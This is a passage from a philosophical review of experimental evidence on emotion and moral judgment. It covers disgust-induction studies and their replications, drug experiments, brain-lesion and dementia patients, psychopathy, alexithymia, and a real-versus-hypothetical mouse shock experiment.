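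The reanalysis did not affect the brain imaging results, but those results are weak evidence about emotion. The same regions are active when people remember events or think about other people's minds, and personal dilemmas give readers more to think about concerning the victim. Even if the activity is emotional, it could result from the verdict, so experimenters have to change people's feelings to find out whether feelings affect verdicts.

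### Induced disgust

Researchers have favoured disgust for this purpose. Landy and Goodwin explain that anger usually involves the thought that someone has done wrong, whereas rotten food can disgust people without any such thought. In *On disgust and moral judgment*, David Pizarro and colleagues separate three claims: that immoral acts cause disgust, that disgust makes moral judgments harsher, and that it can make people condemn acts they would otherwise think innocent. They regard the last claim as the most interesting and the least supported.

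Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 highly suggestible people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the others. Participants then read six stories, three of them containing their word, about acts such as bribery and shoplifting. The analysis covered the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acts' wrongness at an average of 73.9 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it didn't.

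Wheatley and Haidt repeated the experiment with 94 people and analysed the results of 63. The gap shrank to 3.8 points, which was statistically significant on one test but not on another. They also added a story about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. On average, participants rated the wrongness of his conduct at 2.7 without the disgust word and 14.0 with it. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something".

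Prinz cites results like these as evidence that emotions are sufficient for moral judgment. But a rating of 14 is close to "not at all morally wrong", so most of the disgusted participants probably did not condemn Dan. Leaving out those who remembered the instruction made sense for testing whether unexplained disgust affects judgment, but it means the results provide little evidence about people who know why they feel disgusted.

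Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues used more ordinary sources of disgust in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). They exposed people to a foul smell, sat them at a filthy desk, asked them to recall a disgusting experience, or showed them a film scene in which a man searches a revolting toilet for his drugs. The smell made moral judgments harsher, but the other three methods did so only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In a pilot study, putting their arms into a slimy substance did not change participants' judgments. Schnall and colleagues suggested that the source of the disgust was too obvious for participants to mistake their disgust for a response to the stories.

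One of the largest effects came from a small experiment that Prinz himself helped run. In 2011 he, Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, then asked them to judge the hypnosis study's original six stories. The 15 people in the bitter group gave much harsher ratings than the others, by 1.09 standard deviations compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch.

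### Larger samples and later analyses

Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments on incidental disgust, 19 of them unpublished. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in judgments. The average was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Small published experiments also tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small experiments that found no effect had gone unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, their estimate fell to −0.01. Such corrections are uncertain, but the effect is tiny even without them.

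Some of that effect may not come from disgust. Participants at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter for putting them there, and viewers of the toilet scene may disapprove of the drug user. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit. They also pooled 13 experiments in which people judged innocent acts like Dan's and found an average effect of 0.21. The seven unpublished experiments of these 13 averaged 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

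Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have larger effects than disgusting pictures or memories. In 2020, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, reported 11 repetitions of the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 participants in total. The drink worked as intended, since people rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. But it hardly affected their moral judgments:

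| Comparison | Original difference (standard deviations) | Difference in the repetitions | 95% confidence interval in the repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter drink and water | 1.09 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| Bitter drink and fruit punch | 1.22 | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.09 |

One of their analyses did favour the original claim. Among participants who had not guessed the experiment's purpose, those who drank the bitter liquid gave an average wrongness rating of 72.4, compared with 67.9 for those who drank water. But those who drank the pleasant punch averaged 72.2, so disgust is a poor explanation of the difference.

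These repetitions rule out an effect anywhere near the size of the original, but not one of 0.11. An experimenter would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment.

Other experiments make it doubtful that disgust has a special role. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had participants put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water made the harshest judgments. But in a second study, imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences. Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally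 moderated by individual sensitivity*, showed people disgusted faces too briefly for them to notice. On average, this made people more willing to accept harming one person to save several, the opposite of what we would expect if disgust amplified moral judgments. *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, which repeated a Japanese study, reports that recalling a disgusting experience did not make judgments harsher.

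A more recent meta-analysis, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini's *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), seems to point the other way. It combined 101 studies and found an average effect of 0.40. But 40 of these studies compared people who are easily disgusted with people who are not, which cannot show what a passing feeling does. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against drawing conclusions about temporary emotions from lasting traits. The average effect in the other 61 studies, which concerned temporary disgust, was 0.30.

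Even that figure is probably too high. Salvo and colleagues used only published studies, ended their search in October 2021, and did not include the 11 repetitions of the bitter-drink experiment. Their tests found little sign of publication bias, but Landy and Goodwin were able to compare published experiments with unpublished ones, and the unpublished ones showed almost no effect.

One of Salvo and colleagues' comparisons is more informative than their overall average. The average effect of disgust was −0.03 in eight studies where it was not directed at anyone and participants judged other people's conduct, but 0.68 in 12 studies where both the disgust and the judgment concerned other people. This fits the idea that a feeling affects moral judgment when it is about the person being judged. But disgust at a person may already involve disapproval of them, and the difference between the two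 groups of studies was only marginally significant after the researchers removed extreme results.

*What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a review of the field, still describes the findings as conflicting and proposes several ways to reconcile them. On incidental disgust, the large direct replication deserves more weight than an average of mostly small published studies. Incidental disgust most likely makes moral judgments very slightly harsher or has no effect on them.

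### Amusement and drugs

In 2006, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tried to use comedy to weaken people's resistance to pushing the man off the footbridge. They showed 79 people either a television comedy sketch or a documentary about a Spanish village. About 24% of those who watched the comedy then approved of pushing the man, compared with about 8% of those who watched the documentary. The comedy made no difference to their answers about the switch case. Valdesolo and DeSteno suggested that amusement counteracts the bad feeling that the push arouses.

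The result is fragile, because only about a dozen people in the experiment approved of pushing. The explanation is also too simple if it means that any pleasant feeling increases approval. Nina Strohminger and colleagues found in 2011 that amusement made people more willing to accept such acts, but elevation, the warm feeling people get from stories of great kindness, made them less willing. Amusement may lead people to take a case less seriously, whether or not it reduces their indignation.

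Drugs may be a better way to change feelings, since they don't add an unrelated joke or smell to the experiment. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about thirty healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, and compared it with a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline. On citalopram, participants were less willing to accept harming someone to save others, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game where rejecting an offer cost the other player money. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy. Crockett and colleagues concluded that the drug had made people more averse to causing harm.

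In 2013, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues tested propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and slows the heart, on 40 volunteers. If a racing heart helped to make the push seem wrong, propranolol should have made people more willing to push. Instead, it made them less willing to accept harms of this kind. This is a problem for the view that moral intuitions are perceptions of bodily arousal, which Prinz's theory of emotion might suggest. But propranolol also acts on the brain, and participants reported no change in mood, so it may not have changed what they felt about the cases.

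Adam Perkins and colleagues reported in 2013 that lorazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety, made people more willing to endorse harming someone in personal dilemmas, as a sentimentalist would expect. But lorazepam is also a sedative, so it may have changed how carefully people thought. All three experiments were small. Together they suggest that drugs can shift moral verdicts, but they don't show that a change in feeling is responsible.

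### What these experiments leave untested

This evidence refutes the strong claim that disgust is sufficient for condemnation, so that anyone who feels disgusted while considering an act will judge it wrong. In the replications of the bitter-drink study, people felt strong disgust but gave much the same verdicts as everyone else. Unless people are very good at recognising irrelevant feelings, the evidence also undermines Haidt's suggestion that they generally treat a flash of feeling as information about an act.

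A sentimentalist can adopt the narrower claim that only integral emotions produce or constitute moral intuitions. Prinz can say that disgust caused by a drink does not express a sentiment against shoplifting, and Kauppinen can say that it does not present shoplifting as wrong. This reply is reasonable. Tickling people during a film may barely change how funny they find it, but that would not show that finding a film funny has nothing to do with being amused by it. The participants who judged the shoplifter may have been angry with him whatever they had drunk, and Landy and Goodwin allow that such unmeasured anger could explain most of their judgment. But if Prinz replies this way, he can no longer cite the early experiments as support for his theory.

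The effect of integral emotion is harder to test because a person's feelings about a case depend on how she understands it. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in 2012 that people who tend to reinterpret upsetting situations in a calmer way were less likely to condemn disgusting but harmless acts. Either their calmness or the reinterpretation itself may explain this. A vivid film of the footbridge case might likewise change both feelings and understanding, by arousing indignation and showing viewers how much the man suffers.

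A good experiment would therefore change participants' indignation at the push, measure the change, and check that they still agreed about what the man did, what he intended and how badly the victim suffered. It would also include a comparable non-moral task, such as spotting breaches of the rules of a game, to check that a drug had not merely made people careless. As with Anna's imagined drug, the experimenters would need to use unfamiliar cases and ask people both how each act strikes them and what they conclude.

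The causal and constitutive views predict different results only if participants take the drug after reading the case, so experiments should use that order. The constitutive view predicts a large effect, so even an experiment with a few hundred people could be strong evidence against it if their indignation vanished and the act still seemed as wrong as before.

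## Is emotion necessary? Brain damage, psychopathy and alexithymia

A bitter drink or a dose of citalopram changes people's feelings briefly and usually only slightly. Brain damage can weaken a person's emotions severely and permanently, and some people seem to have had weak moral emotions all their lives. Prinz and other sentimentalists cite both groups as evidence that nobody can make moral judgments without emotion, but the groups bear on different claims. Studies of adults who lose their emotions can show whether people need a feeling each time they make a moral judgment. Researchers have to study people who lacked feelings from childhood to find out whether people need feelings to become capable of moral judgment.

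### Adults with frontal brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is in the lower middle of the frontal lobes and helps produce the bodily responses involved in emotion. Adults with damage to it on both sides, often from a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery, tend to keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but they show much less compassion, shame and guilt than before.

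In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 short scenarios to six such patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. All six patients had abnormally weak skin responses to disturbing pictures, and a psychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Each scenario ended with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" The researchers separated personal from impersonal dilemmas, following Greene, and then divided the personal ones by how far the comparison groups agreed. In low-conflict scenarios almost everyone said no, for example to abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. In high-conflict scenarios people disagreed, for example about smothering one's crying baby to stop soldiers from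 finding and killing a group of people in hiding.

| Scenarios | Number | Patients' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | Not significantly different from either comparison group |
| Impersonal | 11 | Not significantly different from either comparison group |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | Always no |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | Odds of "yes" 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage |

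If healthy people said yes a third of the time, patients whose odds were 4.7 times as high would say yes about 70% of the time. This estimate is very imprecise because there were only six patients, but the patients approved more often than both comparison groups in all 13 high-conflict scenarios.

Other patients have shown the same pattern. Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, compared seven Italian patients with 12 healthy people. The patients were quicker and more willing to call personal harms acceptable, but their answers about impersonal and non-moral cases were normal.

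Neither team measured what participants felt about the scenarios. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, partly filled this gap by recording skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Moretto's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Social Actions and Decisions* (2010), reports that eight patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, seven people with damage outside the frontal lobes and 18 healthy people considered 45 dilemmas. Each dilemma stayed on the screen for 45 seconds before participants were asked whether an action was appropriate. The ventromedial patients again approved more personal harms. Healthy participants had a skin response before approving these harms, but the ventromedial patients did not. Healthy people with stronger responses also gave fewer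 utilitarian answers.

This is the best evidence that missing emotion explains the patients' verdicts. The patients also made more errors on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, so they had some trouble suppressing automatic responses. But that trouble should have made them less utilitarian if, as Greene thinks, people have to overcome an emotional response to approve of pushing the man. The skin responses also count against a simple sentimentalist view, because healthy people had them before approving a harm. These people may have resembled the utilitarian who feels indignant at the push and favours it anyway. If so, their verdicts were distinct from the arousal that influenced them.

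### Why the same patients refuse unfair offers

The patients' behaviour in the ultimatum game makes it harder to describe them as unemotional. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, which Koenigs and Tranel attributed to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, concludes that altered emotional responsiveness is too simple an explanation of both results, though it notes that the game involves real money and the dilemmas are imaginary.

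Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage affects different emotions differently. The patients feel little concern for the people in a story but lose their tempers when someone provokes them. Another possibility is that the patients are less averse to harming others, since a player who refuses an unfair offer also deprives the proposer of money. That would match the results for citalopram, which seemed to strengthen this aversion and had the opposite effects to the brain damage on both tasks. But this comparison is weak evidence because it involves only a few patients and a small drug experiment.

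Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose that the vmPFC both generates and revises emotions. When a person considers the push, the vmPFC compares the act with a principle such as "do not kill innocent lives" and helps to produce an aversion to it. It can then weaken that aversion given the lives at stake. In the ultimatum game, it normally reduces the player's annoyance by considering the money she stands to gain. Damage to the vmPFC would therefore remove the aversion to the push and leave the annoyance in the game unchecked.

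Their account fits the results, but it supports sentimentalism less strongly than sentimentalists might want. If the brain has to compare the push with a moral principle before it can produce the aversion, some moral assessment comes before the emotion. A moral grammarian could accept the account and say that the aversion only helps a rule outweigh a conflicting consideration.

### Failed attempts to harm

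Dilemmas force people to choose between evils. Koenigs also asked participants what they would do, and someone might refuse to abandon her baby because she would go to prison, without thinking it wrong. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) avoided both problems by having participants judge someone else's conduct on a scale from forbidden to permissible. They tested nine patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people. In one set of stories, a woman puts powder in a friend's coffee. The stories vary whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and whether it is actually sugar, so the friend lives, or poison, so the friend dies.

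The patients' ratings were normal for harmless acts, accidents and successful attempts to harm. But they judged failed attempts, such as giving a friend sugar in the belief that it was poison, much more leniently than the other groups did. All nine patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidental harm. The other groups, on average, rated accidental harm as more permissible, though the difference was not statistically significant.

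Young and colleagues explain this by a difficulty in reacting emotionally to things that one has to infer or imagine. The reader is told about a death but has to work out an intention to kill. The patients rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, so they seem to have known that the woman meant to kill her friend but given it little weight.

This result is harder to explain than the dilemma results for someone who thinks that emotions only follow moral judgments, because no rule in favour of saving lives competes with the rule against poisoning people. But the experimenters did not measure emotion during the task, and the patients may instead have trouble imagining things. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, suggests that such patients neglect whatever lies outside their present experience,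 including other people's intentions and the future effects of their own actions. A patient who cannot vividly imagine the friend's death may therefore both feel little about the attempt and judge it leniently, without the lack of feeling causing the leniency.

### Damage in childhood

People whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) was damaged in adulthood had learned right from wrong while their emotions were normal. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes research by Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues on patients whose vmPFC was damaged by the age of 16. The researchers gave them 50 scenarios. Among the low-conflict ones, they separated those in which a person would break a moral rule for her own benefit from those in which she would break it to help others.

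People with early damage were more likely than any other group to approve of self-serving acts. One patient, injured early in childhood, said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. Those injured before age five approved of such acts most often, followed by those injured between eight and 17. People injured as adults, like healthy people, rarely approved of them. This order is striking because brains usually recover better from early injuries than from later ones.

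Taber-Thomas and colleagues think the vmPFC helps children learn that selfish acts are unpleasant. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and gets told off, and an intact vmPFC lets these experiences shape how she later feels about grabbing. Once she has learned the rule, she can apply it even if the region is later damaged. May's and Nichols's theories predict much the same, since both allow that feelings influence which moral rules people learn. The evidence from childhood damage therefore supports a role for emotion in moral development, but it doesn't show that adults need to feel an emotion to make a moral judgment.

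It also does not show that people without a working vmPFC never acquire morality. The patients with early damage approved of most acts that broke a rule to help others, such as lying to save people from injury. They apparently thought other people's welfare mattered, but gave it too little weight when their own interests were involved. Early injury may also disrupt schooling, friendships and self-control, any of which could affect what a child learns about morality.

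### Dementia, memory loss and the amygdala

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes and often makes people indifferent to events that would upset most people, such as losing a job. In 2005 Mario Mendez and colleagues found that patients with frontotemporal dementia were more willing than those with Alzheimer's disease to push the man off the footbridge. Both diseases impair thinking in general, so this difference is some evidence that the loss of emotion mattered.

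Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, gave Koenigs's scenarios to 13 patients and 19 healthy people. Unlike patients whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood, these patients gave more abnormal answers to the low-conflict personal scenarios. In one of these, a driver can keep blood off the car's leather seats by leaving a bleeding hiker by the roadside, where he will probably lose his leg. The researchers call approval of such acts utilitarian, but "selfish" would be more accurate, because losing a leg is a much greater harm than stained seats. In approving of such acts, the patients resemble people whose vmPFC was damaged in childhood.

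Patients who were worse at processing emotion in faces gave more of these answers, even after the researchers controlled for general mental decline and grammatical ability. The researchers consider whether the disease dulls reactions to mildly emotional cases before strongly emotional ones. That would require the low-conflict scenarios to be less emotional than the high-conflict ones, but the ten people who rated them for Koenigs and colleagues found both equally emotional. The patients also did worse on tests of memory, reasoning and language comprehension. An emotional deficit may explain why they would abandon the hiker, but they could also give that answer because they lost track of the three-screen story.

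Some patients with damage to the hippocampus shift in the opposite direction. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobes, helps people to remember events and imagine scenes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the same 50 scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain and to 11 healthy men. The patients approved fewer harmful acts that would save lives and had stronger skin responses than the healthy men. Afterwards, the patients said that they had followed an emotional instinct. The healthy men said that they had felt averse to the harm, but had also pictured the consequences and thought about future benefits.

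McCormick and colleagues suggest that the hippocampal patients could not picture the people they would save, so nothing offset their aversion to killing. Patients with vmPFC damage also have difficulty imagining scenes, but lack the aversion. The comparison therefore partly separates emotion from imagination. If both groups imagine the scenes poorly and only one reacts strongly to them, the difference in emotion plausibly explains why their verdicts move in opposite directions. But five patients is a very small sample, and a patient who cannot picture the outcome may become aroused because he finds the choice difficult rather than because he is averse to killing.

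Damage to a brain region associated with emotion may change moral judgment for reasons other than a loss of emotion. In a 2022 study, Jack van Honk and colleagues tested five people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of a structure that many psychologists associate with fear. These people refused to sacrifice one person even when thousands would die as a result. If less emotion simply meant more utilitarian answers, they should have approved more sacrifices than healthy people. Van Honk and colleagues think the damage prevented them from weighing outcomes, an ability that few people would have classed as emotional.

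### Psychopathy

Researchers usually identify psychopaths with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which scores features such as callousness, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and a criminal history. Koh notes that psychopathy is not an official diagnosis, and that earlier psychiatrists used the word for many conditions. The checklist makes studies easier to compare, but two people can get the same score with different combinations of features, so a high score does not show that someone lacks any particular emotion.

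In the best-known experiment, carried out in 1995, James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals whether acts such as hitting another child or talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them. Young children answer this question differently for moral and conventional rules. Blair thought people learn to treat hitting as a moral matter because a victim's distress upsets them, so he expected psychopaths to see hitting, like talking in class, as wrong only while a rule forbids it.

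The psychopaths did fail to distinguish moral from conventional rules, but in the opposite way from what Blair expected. They said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to show that they had learned to respect rules, since they all had reason to want to be released. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong. That finding supports Blair's theory better than their answers about authority do, although a person may not mention the victim and still know that the act is wrong because of what it does to the victim.

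In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the task that made it pointless to call every act a moral wrong. They told 109 prisoners that half of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Prisoners with higher total scores on the psychopathy checklist did no worse than the others. Some components of the checklist were related to performance, as was IQ.

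Blair's result therefore gives little support to the claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But a prisoner could do well on the new task by working out what most people would say, just as an atheist can pick out which acts Catholics consider sins. The experiment shows that psychopaths know how other people make the distinction, but not that they make it themselves or that hitting a child seems wrong to them.

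Trolley-style dilemmas are useful because no answer is obviously the respectable one. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones, and the psychopaths showed the same pattern of answers as the others. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. With only 14 psychopaths, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference. In 2012 Koenigs and colleagues divided psychopathic prisoners by anxiety level and found that only the less anxious ones were unusually willing to accept personal harms.

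In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with more than 4,000 participants. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to be more willing to accept harm in dilemmas and to show less mature moral reasoning, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.10. Even the larger one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. Many participants were ordinary people with somewhat higher or lower scores, so we can learn little from their answers about the rare person who feels no remorse at all. Still, if remorse and sympathy were as important to moral verdicts as Prinz believes, one would expect a stronger relationship.

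### Alexithymia

People with alexithymia find it hard to identify and describe their own emotions. Alexithymia varies in degree, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, asking people, for example, whether they are often confused about what they are feeling.

In 2011 Nancy Koven reported that people who were less clear about their own emotions tended to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani investigated why in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014). Someone might approve of pushing the man because she feels little concern for him, or because she feels concern but reasons her way past it. People with stronger alexithymic traits were more likely to approve of personal harms, and their lower concern for the victim statistically explained the connection. This evidence suggests that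 lack of sympathy, rather than confusion about one's feelings, leads to the utilitarian answers. However, both measures relied on self-report, and someone who has trouble recognising her feelings may report less concern than she has.

Autism complicates the picture because many autistic people are also alexithymic. In 2016 Patil, Silani and two colleagues compared a small group of autistic adults with non-autistic adults and found no overall difference in their answers to emotional dilemmas. When they separated the two sets of traits statistically, alexithymic traits were associated with more utilitarian answers, through lower concern for the victim. Autistic traits were associated with fewer such answers, because people with more autistic traits found demanding social situations more distressing. These opposing tendencies cancelled out, so a researcher who compared only the group averages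 would have wrongly concluded that emotion made no difference.

Rebecca Brewer and colleagues had separated autism from alexithymia differently in 2015, by comparing autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. Participants read statements meant to arouse an emotion, such as a threat, and judged which emotion each would arouse and whether it was morally acceptable to say. Alexithymia predicted the moral judgments of non-autistic participants but not those of autistic participants, who did not seem to base their judgments on emotional information. Being autistic did not in itself predict what people found acceptable. The autistic participants may have reached similar judgments in a different way, perhaps by applying rules, which rationalists would expect to be possible.

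None of this shows what happens to moral judgment when feelings are absent, because people who have trouble naming a feeling may still have it. A man who storms out of a meeting and later says he had a headache may well have been angry. On most sentimentalist theories, his anger could play its role in moral judgment without his labelling it. Prinz's theory requires only that he perceived the bodily changes, and Kauppinen's only that the anger made someone's conduct appear wrong to him. It would count against Kauppinen's theory if the man experienced nothing at all, but a questionnaire about naming emotions cannot establish that.

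Researchers could test whether alexithymic people judge differently because they lack emotion or because they have trouble naming it. They could present the footbridge case and record participants' skin responses, facial muscle activity and willingness to help the victim's family. Some participants would react normally without being able to say what they felt, and others would hardly react. If only those who hardly reacted found the push more acceptable than people without alexithymia do, lack of emotion would be the likelier explanation. If both groups did, trouble naming emotions might itself matter, for instance because people discount feelings they cannot identify.

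### What the patients' verdicts imply

Most people in these groups still judge most wrong acts to be wrong, despite their damaged or unusual emotions. Adults with vmPFC damage reject self-serving cruelty and condemn people who successfully poison someone. Psychopathic prisoners can pick out the moral offences from a list. These groups' judgments differ most from other people's in sacrificial dilemmas, failed attempts to harm and, for some groups, temptations to benefit oneself at others' expense.

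Even the patients' abnormal verdicts are moral judgments. A patient who says that a parent should smother the baby to save the group has taken a side on a question that divides healthy people, and many philosophers would defend her answer. Koenigs and colleagues claim that emotion is necessary for normal judgments about such dilemmas. Prinz's first premise is the much broader claim that emotion is necessary for moral judgment at all. His argument that emotions constitute moral judgments needs this broader claim, and these patients count against it unless he can explain their ordinary verdicts in some other way.

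The evidence is less damaging to the view that moral intuitions are emotions. Kauppinen can say that leaving the hiker to bleed no longer seems wrong to a patient, and that she believes it is wrong only because she remembers the rule. This would explain why she misjudges cases where rules conflict, or where a wrongful intention leads to no harm. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers recorded only verdicts, not whether the acts seemed wrong to the patients. An interviewer could ask each patient whether the act seems wrong to her or whether she is relying on what she was taught. People who lost their emotions as adults should be able to compare how such acts seem now with how they used to seem, provided they have noticed the change.

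### Three sentimentalist replies

Sentimentalists can defend the broader claim by saying that the patients' old sentiments have survived. A patient injured at 50 might still be disposed to feel guilty about theft even though her injury prevents the guilt itself, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. This would explain why people injured as children do worse, since they had less time to acquire sentiments. But on Prinz's definition, a patient who feels nothing about a theft is not judging it wrong, even if her sentiment is intact, just as the calm speaker who condemns tax evasion is not judging that wrong.

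The reply also fits poorly with the patients' judgments of failed attempts. If surviving sentiments guide these judgments, a patient with a lifelong sentiment against murder should condemn a would-be poisoner as firmly after the injury as before, but the patients did not. Researchers could test the reply further by asking patients about a kind of wrongdoing they could not have met before the injury, such as abuse of a new technology. A sentimentalist should expect them to have more trouble judging it than judging theft. The comparison would need care, because an old sentiment against deceiving or hurting people might also apply to the new case.

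A bolder reply is that people without moral emotions use moral words without having moral concepts. The philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out in 1952 that someone can call an act wrong in inverted commas, meaning only that others call it wrong. This may describe some psychopaths, and it fits Blair's finding that they seldom mention the victim. It fits patients whose brains were injured in adulthood much less well. A woman who goes blind at 50 keeps her concept of red, and it would be odd if a brain injury removed a patient's concept of wrongness but left her able to discuss theft as sensibly as ever.

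This reply is testable only if its defenders have a criterion for having the concept that does not mention feelings. The criterion could be thinking an act wrong even where everyone permits it, citing the harm to the victim, or extending a judgment to new cases without being told what others think. Psychopaths might fail such tests. But if people who feel no guilt or sympathy passed them all, there would be little reason to deny that they have the concept.

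The most defensible reply is that the damage leaves some emotion intact. The patients who refuse unfair offers are capable of anger. In *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces interpersonal disgust*, Ciaramelli, Sperotto and colleagues report that ten patients were less reluctant than other people to do things like wear a busker's scarf, but avoided contaminated objects about as much. Psychopaths get angry too. Prinz holds that anger is the usual response to a stranger's offence against a person, so patients with no guilt might still feel enough anger to condemn the poisoner. A skin response to a photograph is too crude a measure to rule this out.

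Researchers can test this by recording patients' reactions as they reject a low-conflict wrong. The results would support the reply if patients show a trace of anger or distress when they read about the hiker, but none in the dilemmas they judge abnormally. If they condemn the driver firmly and show no reaction, a sentimentalist can still appeal to Hume's calm passions and suppose that the measures missed a feeling. Researchers could then compare patients with different degrees of emotional loss. If emotion is necessary, those with the least feeling left should condemn ordinary wrongs least reliably. In Koenigs and colleagues' study, one patient had only a mild loss of guilt and the other five had a severe one, and all six rejected every low-conflict wrong.

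## Hypothetical and real cases, detached and engaged judges

Most of the verdicts in these studies concern written stories, so nobody is actually hurt. A sentimentalist may object that people feel little about such stories, and would judge differently if they stood on the footbridge themselves. This objection conflates whether a case is real or imagined with whether the person judging it is emotionally engaged or detached. Wilma, who rejects slavery after a novel upsets her, is engaged with an imagined case. Mr Jaded deals with real rudeness every day and reports feeling nothing. Someone who labels hundreds of imagined cases for an AI company is probably detached.

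Experiments on real cases often compare what people do in the real case with what they say about an imagined one. A student may think she ought to redirect an electric shock and still be unable to press the button. A gap between stated and actual choices therefore does not always reflect a difference in moral judgment, and feeling is only one possible cause of the gap.

### Shocks to mice and people

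For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation. Of these readers, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of the students in the room did not press it.

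Real mice presumably arouse more feeling than mice in a description. If feeling makes people refuse to harm one to save several, as Greene's theory holds, more students should have refused to press the button when the mice were real. The problem for Greene is limited, because pressing the button resembles the switch case, where he expects feeling to matter little. But the students did feel uncomfortable about the choice, rating their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and 59 gave the highest rating. Those with more empathy for animals felt more uncomfortable but were no more or less likely to press.

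One or two weeks earlier, the students in the room had also judged ten written dilemmas. Their answers predicted how much they would doubt their decision about the mice and how uncomfortable they would feel, but not what they would do. For the students who only read about the mice, answers to the same dilemmas did predict their choice. The odds ratios were 2.14 for the readers and 1.35 for the students in the room, where 1 means no relationship. Both are above 1, and the groups don't necessarily differ just because only one result was significant. The readers also answered everything in one sitting, so they may simply have wanted to be consistent.

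Several explanations of the gap between 34% and 16% do not involve feeling. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people misjudge how they would act in a situation they have never faced, or that they answer written dilemmas partly to look virtuous. Doubt about the set-up could also explain the gap, since the students in the room were on average 55% sure that no shock would come. However, the results were much the same when the researchers took this doubt into account.

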